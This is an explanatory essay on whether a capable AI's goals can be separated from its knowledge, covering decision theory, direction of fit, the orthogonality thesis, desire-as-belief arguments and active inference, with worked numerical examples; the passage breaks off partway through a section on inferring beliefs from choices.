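# Can a Capable AI Be Built Whose Goals Cannot Be Separated from Its Knowledge?

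## What does it mean to separate an AI's goals from its knowledge?

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions. To do so, it needs information about the world and something that determines which outcomes it works towards. Researchers usually call these its knowledge and its goals, and many textbook designs keep them separate. It is less clear whether a capable, general-purpose AI has to be built this way, or whether its goals and knowledge could be so intertwined that nobody could read or change one without the other. This matters in practice because people who find a fault in a finished system's goals would like to correct it without damaging what the system has learned.

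How far a machine's goals can be separated from its knowledge varies, and two simple machines show the extremes. A route planner takes a map and a destination as separate inputs, so a user can change either without changing the other. The simplest kind of thermostat has no dial, just a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch at, say, 18 degrees. Closing the switch both registers that the room is cold and turns on the heat. If a technician bends the strip so that the switch closes at 16, we could say that the thermostat has a lower target or that it now registers fewer rooms as cold. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and the thermostat has no other part we could examine to tell which is correct.

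The computer scientist John McCarthy thought it reasonable to credit even a thermostat with beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that such talk is legitimate when it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict the machine or repair it. He thought it was easiest to justify for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for systems whose structure people understand very incompletely, as is now the case with large neural networks.

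### The parts of an agent

In this report, an agent's goal is whatever in the agent determines which outcomes it steers towards. Its knowledge is whatever in it represents how things are and what would follow from its actions. A belief is a single item of that knowledge, true or false. Knowledge often takes the form of a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. A utility function is one way to write down a goal, giving each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed.

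Decision theory joins these parts in one formula. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

It then takes the action with the highest total. P represents the knowledge and U represents the goal. Suppose a planner is choosing a road to the airport, and arriving on time is worth 10 and arriving late 0. The motorway gives a 0.9 chance of arriving on time and the coast road 0.7, so the motorway wins by 9 to 7. If the planner learns of roadworks and lowers the motorway's chance to 0.5, the coast road wins by 7 to 5. If instead the chances stay at 0.9 and 0.7, but the passenger starts to care about the sea view and the planner adds 3 points for it, the coast road wins by 10 to 9. So a change in P and a change in U can produce the same change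 of policy.

The numbers in U represent an ordering of outcomes, and their particular values mean little. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that two utility functions express the same preferences if multiplying one by a positive constant and adding a constant gives the other.

A policy need not contain P or U. The thermostat's whole policy is "below 18 degrees, heat on", and a long enough table of such rules could control a much more complicated machine. A goal-conditioned policy receives the goal as an input, so its user can change the goal even when the rest of the system can't be separated into parts.

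Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by testing how behaviour responds to new information. Abel and Ho describe goals as states that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. In experiments with rats, an experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. Researchers take it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops running to the old place, whereas a rat that keeps going there has a habit, which is closer to an entry in the table of rules.

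### Direction of fit and Hume's account of motives

Philosophers typically distinguish beliefs from goals by their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe supplied the usual illustration in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket (Thompson 1998, *Intention*). Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should match the world, while goals are like the shopper's list because the agent tries to make the world match them. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Direction of Fit* (2013) calls these mind-to-world fit for beliefs and world-to-mind fit for desires.

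The idea goes back to David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739–40, that a passion does not represent anything. Being angry no more represents a fact than being more than five feet tall does. Only representations can be true or false, so nothing we discover by reason can contradict a passion itself. We use reason to learn what causes what, and the prospect of pleasure or pain moves us to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and without some such want the sum would not lead him to do anything. In a later version, Hume still held that reason, in the strict sense of judging truth and falsehood, moves the will only insofar as it affects some passion.

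Hume accepted that desires can depend on beliefs. A man may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and stop longing for it when somebody convinces him that he is mistaken, but he still likes things that taste good. A test of whether an agent's goals stay the same while its beliefs change therefore has to look at what the agent wants for its own sake, because its intermediate aims should change as it learns new facts.

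Modern philosophers condensed all this into the "Humean" doctrine that belief alone never motivates, though scholars disagree about how closely it matches Hume's own views. Sandis concludes in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* that Hume's views cannot be placed in the modern debates at all.

Turning direction of fit into a test has proved hard. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that, roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when it appears to the agent not to be so, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and to dispose the agent to bring it about. Sobel and Copp (2001) gave counterexamples in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road but still believes the road is dry. Someone certain that 2 + 2 = 4 will keep believing it no matter how things appear. Desires can fail the test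 too, as when a fair-weather fan stops wanting the 49ers to win once they start losing.

The examples rest on a dilemma about the "perception" in Smith's test. If it is a mere appearance, the agent can dismiss it and keep the belief. If the agent has to accept it as evidence, the test already contains a belief and cannot explain what beliefs are. Sobel and Copp think a version about what agents *ought* to do also fails. It says that a belief should be true, while a desire need only be capable of satisfaction, but this assumes the difference between truth and satisfaction that the account was supposed to explain.

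Despite these objections, Anscombe's contrast still describes two different jobs. But the objections weaken the case for identifying a state's job from its behaviour. A researcher who sorted a neural network's internal states by checking which ones disappear under contrary evidence would mistake stubborn beliefs for goals and easily changed goals for beliefs. The thermostat's switch poses a different problem because it seems to do both jobs at once.

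### Four senses of "separate"

The claim that an agent's goals and knowledge are separate can mean any of four things, and a system can pass the test for one but fail the test for another.

Goals and knowledge are stored separately if an engineer can point to one part of the system that holds the goal and another that holds the knowledge. This is true of the route planner, and of the planners and belief-desire-intention agents that AI researchers have built for decades. But a goal stored separately can still depend on the knowledge for its meaning. Suppose the route planner stores its destination in a separate memory slot as "junction 4117". That entry means nothing without the map, and if the mapmaker renumbers the junctions, the same entry refers to a different town.

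Independent change means that someone can alter either an AI's goals or its knowledge while leaving the other as it was. The test is to change one and check whether the other has changed. A system can pass this test without storing the two separately. Suppose a heater has a target of 20 degrees and a reading of 17, but stores only their sum, 37, in one register and their difference, 3, in another. Neither register holds the target or the reading. A technician can still raise the target to 22 by adding 2 to both registers, which gives 39 and 5. The reading is half the difference between the registers, so it remains 17. A neural network might be like this on a much larger scale, with goals and knowledge spread over the same connections but separately adjustable by anyone who knew the right combination of changes.

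McCarthy saw a difficulty with the idea of changing one component while the other stays as it was. He wanted to call a machine's action deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different, so he had to imagine changing the intentions alone. He illustrated the difficulty with a quantity that depends on x, y and z, all equal to 1. Within the theory, one can ask what happens if x becomes 2 and the others stay fixed, but someone may object that in the world, y would have been 3 if x were 2. According to McCarthy, a division into components that vary one at a time usually exists only in approximate models of the world. If he is right, independent change is a matter of degree, and whether a system has it can depend on the level of detail at which one describes the system.

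The third sense, identifiability, is whether someone studying the agent can work out which part is goal and which is knowledge. This depends on what the observer can see. In the airport example, somebody who sees only the car turning onto the coast road cannot tell whether the cause was roadworks or a new fondness for the sea, even though P and U are stored separately inside the planner and can be changed separately. The fair-weather fan is the reverse case. Her friends can tell that she believes the 49ers are losing and that she no longer wants them to win, but they cannot change the belief without also changing the want.

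The last sense, independent content, requires that the goal can be stated without using the agent's own concepts of the world (its ontology). A chess program's goal meets this requirement because the rules of chess define checkmate without reference to how any program represents a position. This is true even if the program is a single trained network that goes straight from board to move, with no separate place for the aim of winning. The "Junction 4117" goal does not meet the requirement, and neither might a goal that a network has learned in training and that is framed in categories with no human equivalent.

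Which sense of separation matters depends on what someone is trying to do. An engineer who wants to correct a system's goals must be able to change them without changing its knowledge, but the two don't have to be stored separately. An auditor who only wants to know what the goals are just needs them to be identifiable.

### What counts as capable

The thermostat shows that goals and knowledge can be inseparable in a very simple machine. Whether the same can be true of a capable one depends on what "capable" means. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, defines an AI as an algorithm that can achieve goals "in varied and general situations", no matter how messy its internal design. Similarly, this report calls an agent capable if it can achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations. A program that can only play chess, even superbly, is not capable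 in this sense.

An agent can have a single final goal that nobody can change and still be very flexible about its intermediate goals. To run a company in order to make paperclips, for example, it would have to hire people, read contracts and repair machines, and each of those would be a goal while the agent was working on it.

### The orthogonality thesis

Discussion of goals and intelligence in AI usually starts from the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. He pictured the two as axes of a graph, where each point is a possible agent. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent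 wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished a weak and a strong form of the thesis. Under the weak form, for any achievable goal, there is some possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make paperclips for the money, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should do at least as well. The entry also records a doubt from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gave some weight to the possibility that only certain goals, such as those about the agent's own sensory inputs, can stay stable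 in powerful systems.

If Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate, an agent could learn every fact, including moral facts, without being pushed towards any particular aim. Bostrom welcomed this support for the orthogonality thesis but did not rely on it. He listed ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. In one, a highly intelligent system might have a constitution so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. The thesis would still hold if builders could make such systems for any given final goal. So the paper that named the thesis allows for minds in which beliefs and desires are not clearly separate.

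Orthogonality does not imply that an agent's goal can be changed independently of its knowledge. Orthogonality is the claim that an intelligent agent could exist with almost any goal, whereas independent change requires that someone can replace a particular agent's goal and keep its knowledge. A warehouse could stock thermostats without dials for every temperature from 5 degrees to 30, and no one could remove the target from any of them. Nor does independent change imply orthogonality, since a design might let its owner switch freely among five goals but be unable to take a sixth.

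Both authors limit the thesis in ways that fit this reading. Bostrom notes that even if a combination is logically possible, giving an agent the goal one wants may not be easy in practice. Yudkowsky writes that the thesis concerns the whole space of designs, and that particular architectures may not be orthogonal. His example is AIXI-tl, a computable relative of a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Its goals can only be functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to rework it to care about creating diamonds in the outside world. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more loosely, roughly as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship, which a reader could easily mistake for a claim about the inside of one agent.

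Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a restricted version: highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not hopelessly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He considers this trivially true for idealised agents with unlimited computing power, because their designs work with any utility function. To extend the claim to agents that could exist in the real world, he imagines one of these ideal agents designing a smaller agent to serve its goal. Anyone who denies the restricted thesis must hold that, for some goal, both this designer and a human society with a million years to try would fail.

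Armstrong notes that the orthogonality thesis would be easy to prove for human-level AIs if each had a separate utility function, because one could swap that function for another. He drops this argument because neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no clear, separate utility function, and he assumes that his agents have none either. He instead describes other ways to get agents with different goals. Builders could copy the enormous range of human motives, attach a simple overseer that punishes an otherwise ordinary AI whenever it neglects a chosen task, or flip some bits at random. He expects that flipping bits would lower the agent's intelligence somewhat, and that restoring the intelligence would undo part of the change in goals. This last method supports orthogonality, because it ends with an intelligent agent that has a different goal, but it does not show that goals can change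 independently of competence, since both changed at each step.

People still confuse the two claims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models learn to predict human writing, which contains its authors' norms as well as facts. A model that picks a likely continuation therefore tends to pick one that is both correct and acceptable, and in this way, Heylighen writes, it does not separate knowledge from values. If he is right, one family of agents fails some test of separation, which Yudkowsky's version of the thesis already allows. That failure would not show that intelligent agents with other goals cannot exist. Heylighen also says that language models take their goals from their users' prompts. That makes them goal-conditioned policies, so at least one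 layer of their goals changes very easily while their learned knowledge stays the same.

Another part of Heylighen's argument applies more broadly, to every capable agent. He argues that an agent that first built a value-neutral model of the world and only then evaluated its options would have far too many possibilities to consider. In chess alone, about 30 possible moves a turn for 60 turns gives some 4 × 10^88 sequences. He concludes that real intelligence must filter for relevance from the start, and that values provide the filter. Exhaustive search is indeed impossible at this scale, but an agent can search efficiently and still have a separate goal. A road network also contains astronomically many routes, yet shortest-path methods find the best one without listing them all, and the destination remains a separate input. Heylighen has open worlds in mind, whereas a road map is small and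 closed, but even in an open world an agent could in principle work out what is relevant from a goal that it stores separately. To exclude this, he would have to show that working out relevance this way always takes too much computation. His main evidence, the success of animals and language models, shows only that filters with values built into them can work.

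## Can one state be both a belief and a goal?

Some philosophers think the human mind contains states that, like the thermostat's metal strip, are both beliefs and goals. Their usual example is moral judgement. When a woman judges that she ought to visit a sick neighbour, she seems to believe something that is true or false, and the same judgement seems to motivate her to go. If Hume was right that belief alone never motivates, she must also have a separate desire, perhaps a general desire to do what she ought. In the 1980s the philosopher J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" for a single state that both describes and motivates, which would make the separate desire unnecessary. An agent that had only besires would have no goals that anyone could read or change separately from its beliefs.

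### Besires

Michael Smith thought that besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires, were incoherent. If one state were both the belief that a door is shut and the desire that it be shut, then when the agent saw the door open, the state would have to disappear as a belief and persist as a desire. This argument relies on Smith's test for direction of fit, which had trouble with the cases of the puddles and the fair-weather fans.

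Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reply that this argument confuses what the belief is about with what the desire is about. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. News that racism is widespread conflicts with her desire but not with her belief, so one state could contain both. According to the notes, Smith then has only an argument from economy, which is that we should not add besires to the list of mental states if beliefs and desires already explain everything.

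Smith also objected that the belief and the desire can exist separately, and this is harder to answer. A severely depressed woman may still believe that she ought to visit her neighbour but no longer want to. If the belief can remain after the desire is gone, she had two states that usually occur together. Smith accepted that a rational person would have both. A defender of besires might answer that depression has changed the woman's judgement, and that she now holds a different belief, which doesn't motivate her but which she would put in the same words. But unless we can tell the two judgements apart without checking whether she goes, this answer makes the theory impossible to test.

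The depressed woman is evidence only about people. Whether the belief and the desire in a state can be separated depends on how the agent is made, and in the thermostat they can't be. So even if Smith is right that humans have no besires, someone might still build a machine that has them, and we need to know how much such a machine could do.

### The hen's food call

Animals provide simpler examples than moral judgement. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) argued that the call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat. She named such representations after the Doctor Dolittle animal that faces both ways.

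Her argument rests on an account of biological function in which, roughly, a signal's function is the effect that explains why animals keep producing it. Hens keep making the food call because chicks respond by coming to the food and eating, so the call directs them. It has this effect only if there is food where the hen is calling, so the call also describes where food is and can be false. The directive and descriptive contents differ, as they did in the case of racism.

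Millikan insists that a pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than a belief and a desire joined together. A hen's food call produces her chick's movement directly, so the chick goes where the hen finds food. It presumably doesn't conclude that there is food by the hen, recall that it wants to eat, or infer that it should go there, as a chick with separate beliefs and desires would. An animal needs some power of inference to use a pure belief or a pure desire, because it has to combine each with the other before it can act.

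This simplicity has a drawback. Millikan notes that only a more advanced mind can store information it has no immediate use for, or represent a goal it does not yet know how to reach. A chick guided only by food calls could not notice where the grain was when it was full and return the next day. It also could not want water without knowing where to find any.

The honeybee is a less clear case. A returning bee dances to show the others where nectar is, and there is evidence that the dance leads them to mark the place on an inner map. Millikan argues that if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation. But suppose bees also used the mark to avoid the place when wasps were nearby. Something else in the bee would then have to determine whether it approached or stayed away. The mark could therefore stop being a goal while remaining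 unchanged, because whether it is a goal depends on how the rest of the bee uses it.

Millikan suspects that humans have kept some of these states, and her most interesting candidate is the intention. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday uses that intention to guide what she does. She also treats the trip as a settled fact when a friend invites her to dinner that evening. Storing the plan twice, once to act on and once to plan around, would be wasteful, so Millikan thinks evolution may have given one representation both functions. The two contents are the same in this case, because the traveller expects to do what she intends to do.

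If Millikan is right about intentions, even very capable agents have some states that are both descriptive and directive. But people form intentions by considering what they believe and what they want. If an airline cancels a traveller's flight to Rome, she gives up her intention to take it but still wants to see Rome. An agent's intentions can therefore be both descriptive and directive even if it forms them from separate beliefs and desires.

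Millikan's other human example is the social norm. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" describes what people do and tells the child what to do, and Millikan suggests that the child may grasp both in one undivided thought. Language models learn from text that contains many such sentences, which is one way they might absorb norms and facts together, as Heylighen thinks they do.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that if simple signals count as pushmi-pullyu representations, the core principles of theories like Millikan's imply that all representations do, which undermines one of the main reasons for introducing the category. If he is right, Millikan's account of content can't explain how beliefs and desires differ from food calls. However, we can still describe, without any theory of content, the difference between an animal that moves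 as soon as it hears a signal and one that can store the information for a purpose it does not yet have.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Desire might still be a kind of belief in an agent much more sophisticated than a chick. Perhaps to want something is to believe that it would be good, and to want it strongly is to believe this with confidence. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis expressed this idea in terms of decision theory and argued that it leads to contradiction. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) sets out his argument and a simpler version that Lewis published in 1996.

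Lewis described a rational agent with two functions. C(A) is the agent's confidence that a proposition A is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. V(A) is how desirable the agent finds A. To work out V(A), the agent considers the different ways in which A could be true and weights the value of each by how likely it is if A is true:

V(A) = Σ V(A and S) × C(S | A)

Here S runs over a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and C(S | A) is the agent's confidence in S on the supposition that A is true. This is the same kind of sum that gave the motorway 9 points in the airport example. As long as the values have an upper and a lower limit, the agent can rescale them to run from 0 to 1, like probabilities. The thesis that desire is belief then becomes an equation:

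V(A) = C(A is good)

Lewis thought this was equivalent to saying that some states are "at once beliefs and desires". If he was right, his argument also applies to besires.

The argument needs two further assumptions. One is that the equation continues to hold when the agent learns something and updates its confidence by Bayes's rule. The other, usually called invariance, is that learning that A is true does not change how much the agent wants A. Suppose that the agent learns A. By invariance its desire for A stays the same, and by the equation this desire must match its new confidence that A is good, which is C(A is good | A). Therefore:

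C(A is good) = V(A) = C(A is good | A)

This means that supposing A to be true must not change the agent's confidence that A is good. An agent's opinions may happen to satisfy this condition, but ordinary learning can change them so that they no longer do.

Suppose a gardener wonders whether it will snow tonight and whether snow would be good for her plants, since it might insulate the roots or break the branches. She considers the four combinations equally likely. Then a neighbour who knows about both weather and plants tells her, "Either it will snow tonight, or snow would be good for your garden." This rules out the combination in which it doesn't snow and snow would be bad for the garden. The other three remain equally likely.

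| Case | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Snow falls, and snow would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Snow falls, and snow would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No snow falls, but snow would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No snow falls, and snow would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, the gardener is 1/2 confident that snow would be good, and she is still 1/2 confident of it if she supposes that it snows, so the condition holds. After the news, her confidence that snow would be good is 2/3, because it would be good in two of the three remaining cases. But if she supposes that it snows, her confidence is still 1/2, because only the top two rows matter and snow is good in just one of them.

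If desire is belief, the gardener should now want snow to degree 2/3. If she then sees snow falling, her confidence that snow is good drops to 1/2, and so should her desire. But under invariance, her desire cannot change. She reasoned correctly throughout, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Lewis kept Bayesian updating and invariance, and rejected the equation of desire with belief.

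Loosening the equation does not help much. Hájek and Pettit point out that the gap can be large, so the argument also works against the claim that desire is nearly equal, or merely proportional, to belief in goodness. For example, if the gardener had first given snow only a 1 in 10 chance, the same news would have raised her confidence that snow was good to 10/11, but her confidence that it was good, supposing it snowed, would have stayed at 1/2.

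### Replies to Lewis

Price (1989) replied to Lewis in *Defending desire-as-belief*, and is one of several philosophers who think a more careful version of the thesis survives. One possible revision matches the gardener's desire to her confidence that snow is good *on the supposition that it snows*. That confidence stayed at 1/2 throughout, so neither the neighbour's news nor the view from the window gives her any reason to change her desire.

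Another weakness of the equation is that confidence that something is good does not measure how good it is. Someone may be certain that a cup of tea would be good and only half sure that a new treatment would save her life. The equation implies that she should want the tea more. *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) argued that both sides should instead say that a rational person's desire for a thing equals its *expected* goodness. If the tea would be worth 1 point and the cure 100, she wants the tea to degree 1 and the treatment to degree 50. Broome concluded that this thesis is consistent with decision theory, and that neither Humeans nor their opponents have to accept the equation that Lewis refuted.

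*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Lewis's invariance assumption contradicts the decision theory he was using, which he took from Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is its value as news. Suppose a job applicant thinks getting the job would be 8 points better than not getting it. If we assign a value of 0 to getting no news, as Jeffrey did, then the news that she has got the job is worth 8 × (1 − P), where P is her confidence that she will get it. That is 7.2 points if she thought she had a 10% chance, but only 0.08 if she was 99% sure. The value falls to 0 as she becomes certain. In this sense of "desire", nobody desires what they already know they have, as Socrates claims in Plato's *Symposium*.

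Even without assuming invariance, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* refutes every version of the thesis that has only two levels of goodness, including the original equation. Versions with many levels, including Broome's, are consistent with decision theory, provided that the content of a claim such as "snow would be good" is not fixed.

Hájek and Pettit had already proposed letting the proposition's content vary. Lewis's argument treats "snow would be good" as the same proposition before and after the news. But some theories of ethics hold that what the gardener means by "good" depends on her own state of mind. On the view G. E. Moore called subjectivism, for instance, when she says that snow would be good, she means that she approves of it. If the news changes her attitudes, it also changes the proposition, perhaps in just the way needed to keep the equation true. Similarly, if the right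 act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own estimates, a change in those estimates changes what "right" means for that agent.

Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy. He pointed out that if we may pick a different proposition for each state of mind, we can almost always find one that the agent believes to the required degree, but that doesn't make it the proposition that snow is objectively good. Another familiar worry is that people could no longer disagree about value, since each would only be reporting her own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit answer that people with similar minds can treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that someone has made a mistake, so they still have something to argue about.

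On Moore's view, however, this reply does little to merge beliefs and goals. If the gardener's belief that snow is good is a belief that she approves of snow, the approval already functions as a desire, and the belief is only about that approval. Changing the belief but not the approval would make her wrong about herself without changing what she wanted.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, found a way to keep the original equation, invariance and a fixed meaning for "good". They separate facts such as whether it snows from facts about value such as whether snow is good, and describe each possible world as a pair made up of one of each. Then they require the agent's probabilities to multiply:

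P(world) = P(its non-evaluative facts) × P(its evaluative facts)

An agent like this can learn any number of ordinary facts without changing its mind about what is good. If its desire for each ordinary outcome equals its belief that the outcome is good, both the equation and invariance continue to hold as it learns. The neighbour's news that "either it will snow, or snow would be good" caused trouble because it mixes the two kinds of fact, and Bradley and List do not guarantee the result for such news. They also do not claim that everyone's beliefs can be divided in this way. If snow tends to fall in the weeks when plants most need protection, then learning that it will snow is evidence that snow would be good, and the gardener *should* want it more. Bradley and List argue that we have no reason to insist on invariance in such cases.

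In their solution, desires become beliefs, but only because the beliefs about value are independent of all the others. An engineer with access to such an agent's probabilities could replace all its beliefs about value and leave its knowledge of ordinary facts untouched. The agent would pass the test for independent change, even though everything in it was a belief.

One can also escape Lewis's argument by changing the decision theory. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* strengthens his result and then lists several escapes. One is to use causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes, not by what it is evidence for.

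None of this settles whether one physical state can be both a belief and a goal. Lewis's argument concerns a fixed equation between two sets of numbers in an ideal reasoner. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* stresses that the thesis says a rational person's desires match her beliefs about goodness, which could be true whether or not the two are the same state. An argument against the match also leaves open how an agent stores C and V. They could share the same registers, as the heater's target and reading did. Nor does the argument apply to an agent that does not update by Bayes's rule, and many real systems do so only approximately or not at all.

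### Goals written as predictions

Some engineers and neuroscientists have also brought goals and beliefs together by writing both as probabilities. In *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, an agent has one probability distribution over what it expects to observe and another that gives high probability to what it would like to observe. It then acts to make its observations match the second distribution. Lionel Levine compares this with the ordinary picture of a utility-maximising agent in *Math for AI Safety* (2026).

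Both kinds of agent start with a world model, which here also includes a rule for how states of the world produce observations. A utility maximiser adds a utility function. An active-inference agent adds a goal distribution, g, over its observations. It measures how surprising an observation would be as −log g(observation), so observations it wants are unsurprising and those it does not want are very surprising. It gives each policy a score, called the expected free energy, and prefers policies with low scores:

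score = expected surprise, measured against g − information the agent expects to gain

Suppose an animal can be warm or cold, and its goal distribution gives 0.9 to warm and 0.1 to cold. Using natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.11 for being warm and 2.30 for being cold. The animal has a 95% chance of being warm if it fluffs up its feathers, a 30% chance if it does nothing, and no chance if it crawls into an ice cave. The third column of the table gives the scores without the information term.

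| Policy | Chance of being warm | Expected surprise against the goal | Expected surprise against its own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluff up feathers | 95% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Do nothing | 30% | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| Enter the ice cave | 0% | 2.30 | 0 |

The animal fluffs up its feathers, as it should. The last column shows what happens if we replace g with the animal's own prediction. The animal then prefers the ice cave, because it knows exactly what it will feel there. Critics of the theory raised this as the "dark room" problem, since an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would look for the most predictable place and stay there. According to Levine, the standard answers are the separate goal distribution and the value placed on information. So in this theory, the most direct way to merge the goal with the agent's predictions produces an agent that wants only predictability.

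With g in place, the theory is closer to ordinary decision theory than it first appears. Levine shows that minimising expected surprise alone is the same as maximising expected utility, if the utility of each observation is log g(observation). Conversely, any bounded utility function over observations equals log g, for some g, plus a constant. For example, utilities of 1 for warm and 0 for cold correspond to a goal distribution of about 0.73 and 0.27. Wanting something therefore remains different from predicting it, even though both can be written in the same notation.

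The information term changes how the agent behaves. A utility maximiser values information only for the better decisions it allows, and it has to plan ahead to work out that value. The active-inference agent values information directly, one step at a time, which Levine describes as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation. The term also makes the size of the utilities matter. Doubling every utility makes no difference to a pure utility maximiser, but it makes the active-inference agent care more about being warm relative to learning.

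Levine describes perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy. They correspond to the two directions of fit and need two different distributions. When a cold animal updates its beliefs, it should conclude that it is cold. If it applied the same update to g, it would come to want to be cold.

### When an agent treats success as evidence

A related approach, called *control as inference*, treats choosing an action as inference from evidence. The designer adds an imaginary event, "success", to the agent's model and makes it more probable when the reward is higher, usually by making its probability proportional to e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the reward. The agent then assumes that it has succeeded and infers which actions it probably took, much as a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. Engineers can therefore use the same algorithms to choose actions and to interpret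 data.

It works well when each action has a certain outcome, because the actions with higher rewards get more weight. When outcomes depend on chance, it has a well-known fault. Suppose that an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 and a 90% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth only 0.5 on average, so the agent should take the sure reward. But if it weights each possible outcome by exp(reward), it gets:

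sure reward: exp(1) = 2.72

gamble: 0.1 × exp(5) + 0.9 × exp(0) = 14.84 + 0.90 = 15.74

If it had no preference between the two beforehand, it now gambles about 85% of the time. It has also changed its mind about the odds. Of the gamble's total weight of 15.74, winning accounts for 14.84, so the agent becomes 94% sure that it will win. (These weights are greater than 1 and so can't be probabilities, but dividing them all by exp(5) fixes that and leaves every comparison the same.)

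The agent has reasoned correctly from a bad assumption. If we know that someone gambled and succeeded, it is very likely that she won. But an agent that is still deciding has no evidence that it will succeed. It has let its goal affect its prediction of what will happen, which we would call wishful thinking in a person.

The standard repair is to hold the world's dynamics fixed while the agent makes its inference. The agent may change its estimate of which action it will take, but not its estimate of what will happen if it takes it. The chance of winning therefore stays at 10%. The agent now has to average the rewards of each action first and apply the exponential afterwards:

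sure reward: exp(1) = 2.72

gamble: exp(0.5) = 1.65

With the repair, the agent chooses the sure reward about 62% of the time. The randomness comes from the method, which gives each action a probability instead of picking the best one. A designer can reduce it by scaling up the rewards. Making them all ten times larger raises the 62% to more than 99%. Without the repair, larger rewards would have made the gamble look even better.

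Active inference as Levine describes it avoids this fault because the agent first predicts what each policy would lead to and only then compares the prediction with g. If we translate the rewards of the same two options into a goal distribution, the sure reward scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5. Seeing how the gamble turned out would also give the agent information worth at most 0.33 on this scale, which raises the gamble's score to no more than 0.83.

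In both methods, goals and beliefs are written as probabilities and go through much the same calculations, but the designer has to stop the goal from altering the agent's picture of the world. Standard active-inference programs for discrete states do this by storing preferences separately from the arrays for how states produce observations, how actions change states, and what the agent believes at the start. A programmer can therefore change the agent's goals without changing its knowledge.

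It does less well on independent content. In Levine's version, g is a distribution over the agent's own observations, so the animal's goal is to feel warm, and a faulty sensor that always registered warmth would satisfy it. A goal about the animal's actual body temperature would have to refer to the hidden states in its world model, so the goal's meaning would depend on how the model divided up the world.

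## Can an observer tell an agent's beliefs from its goals?

The programmer of an active-inference agent knows which array holds its preferences because she put them there. Someone who can only watch an agent has to infer its beliefs and goals from what it does. Ordinary choices are not enough to tell the two apart, even if the agent is perfectly rational and the observer knows how it would choose among any set of bets.

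Suppose Clara is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Carrying the umbrella is worth 6 to her in either case, and leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Her neighbour Hugo puts the chance of rain at 0.2. His utilities are Clara's multiplied by 2.5 if it rains and by 0.625 if it stays dry.

| | Chance of rain | Carrying (rain / dry) | Leaving (rain / dry) | Expected utility of carrying | Expected utility of leaving |
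|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.5 | 6 / 6 | 0 / 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Hugo | 0.2 | 15 / 3.75 | 0 / 6.25 | 6 | 5 |

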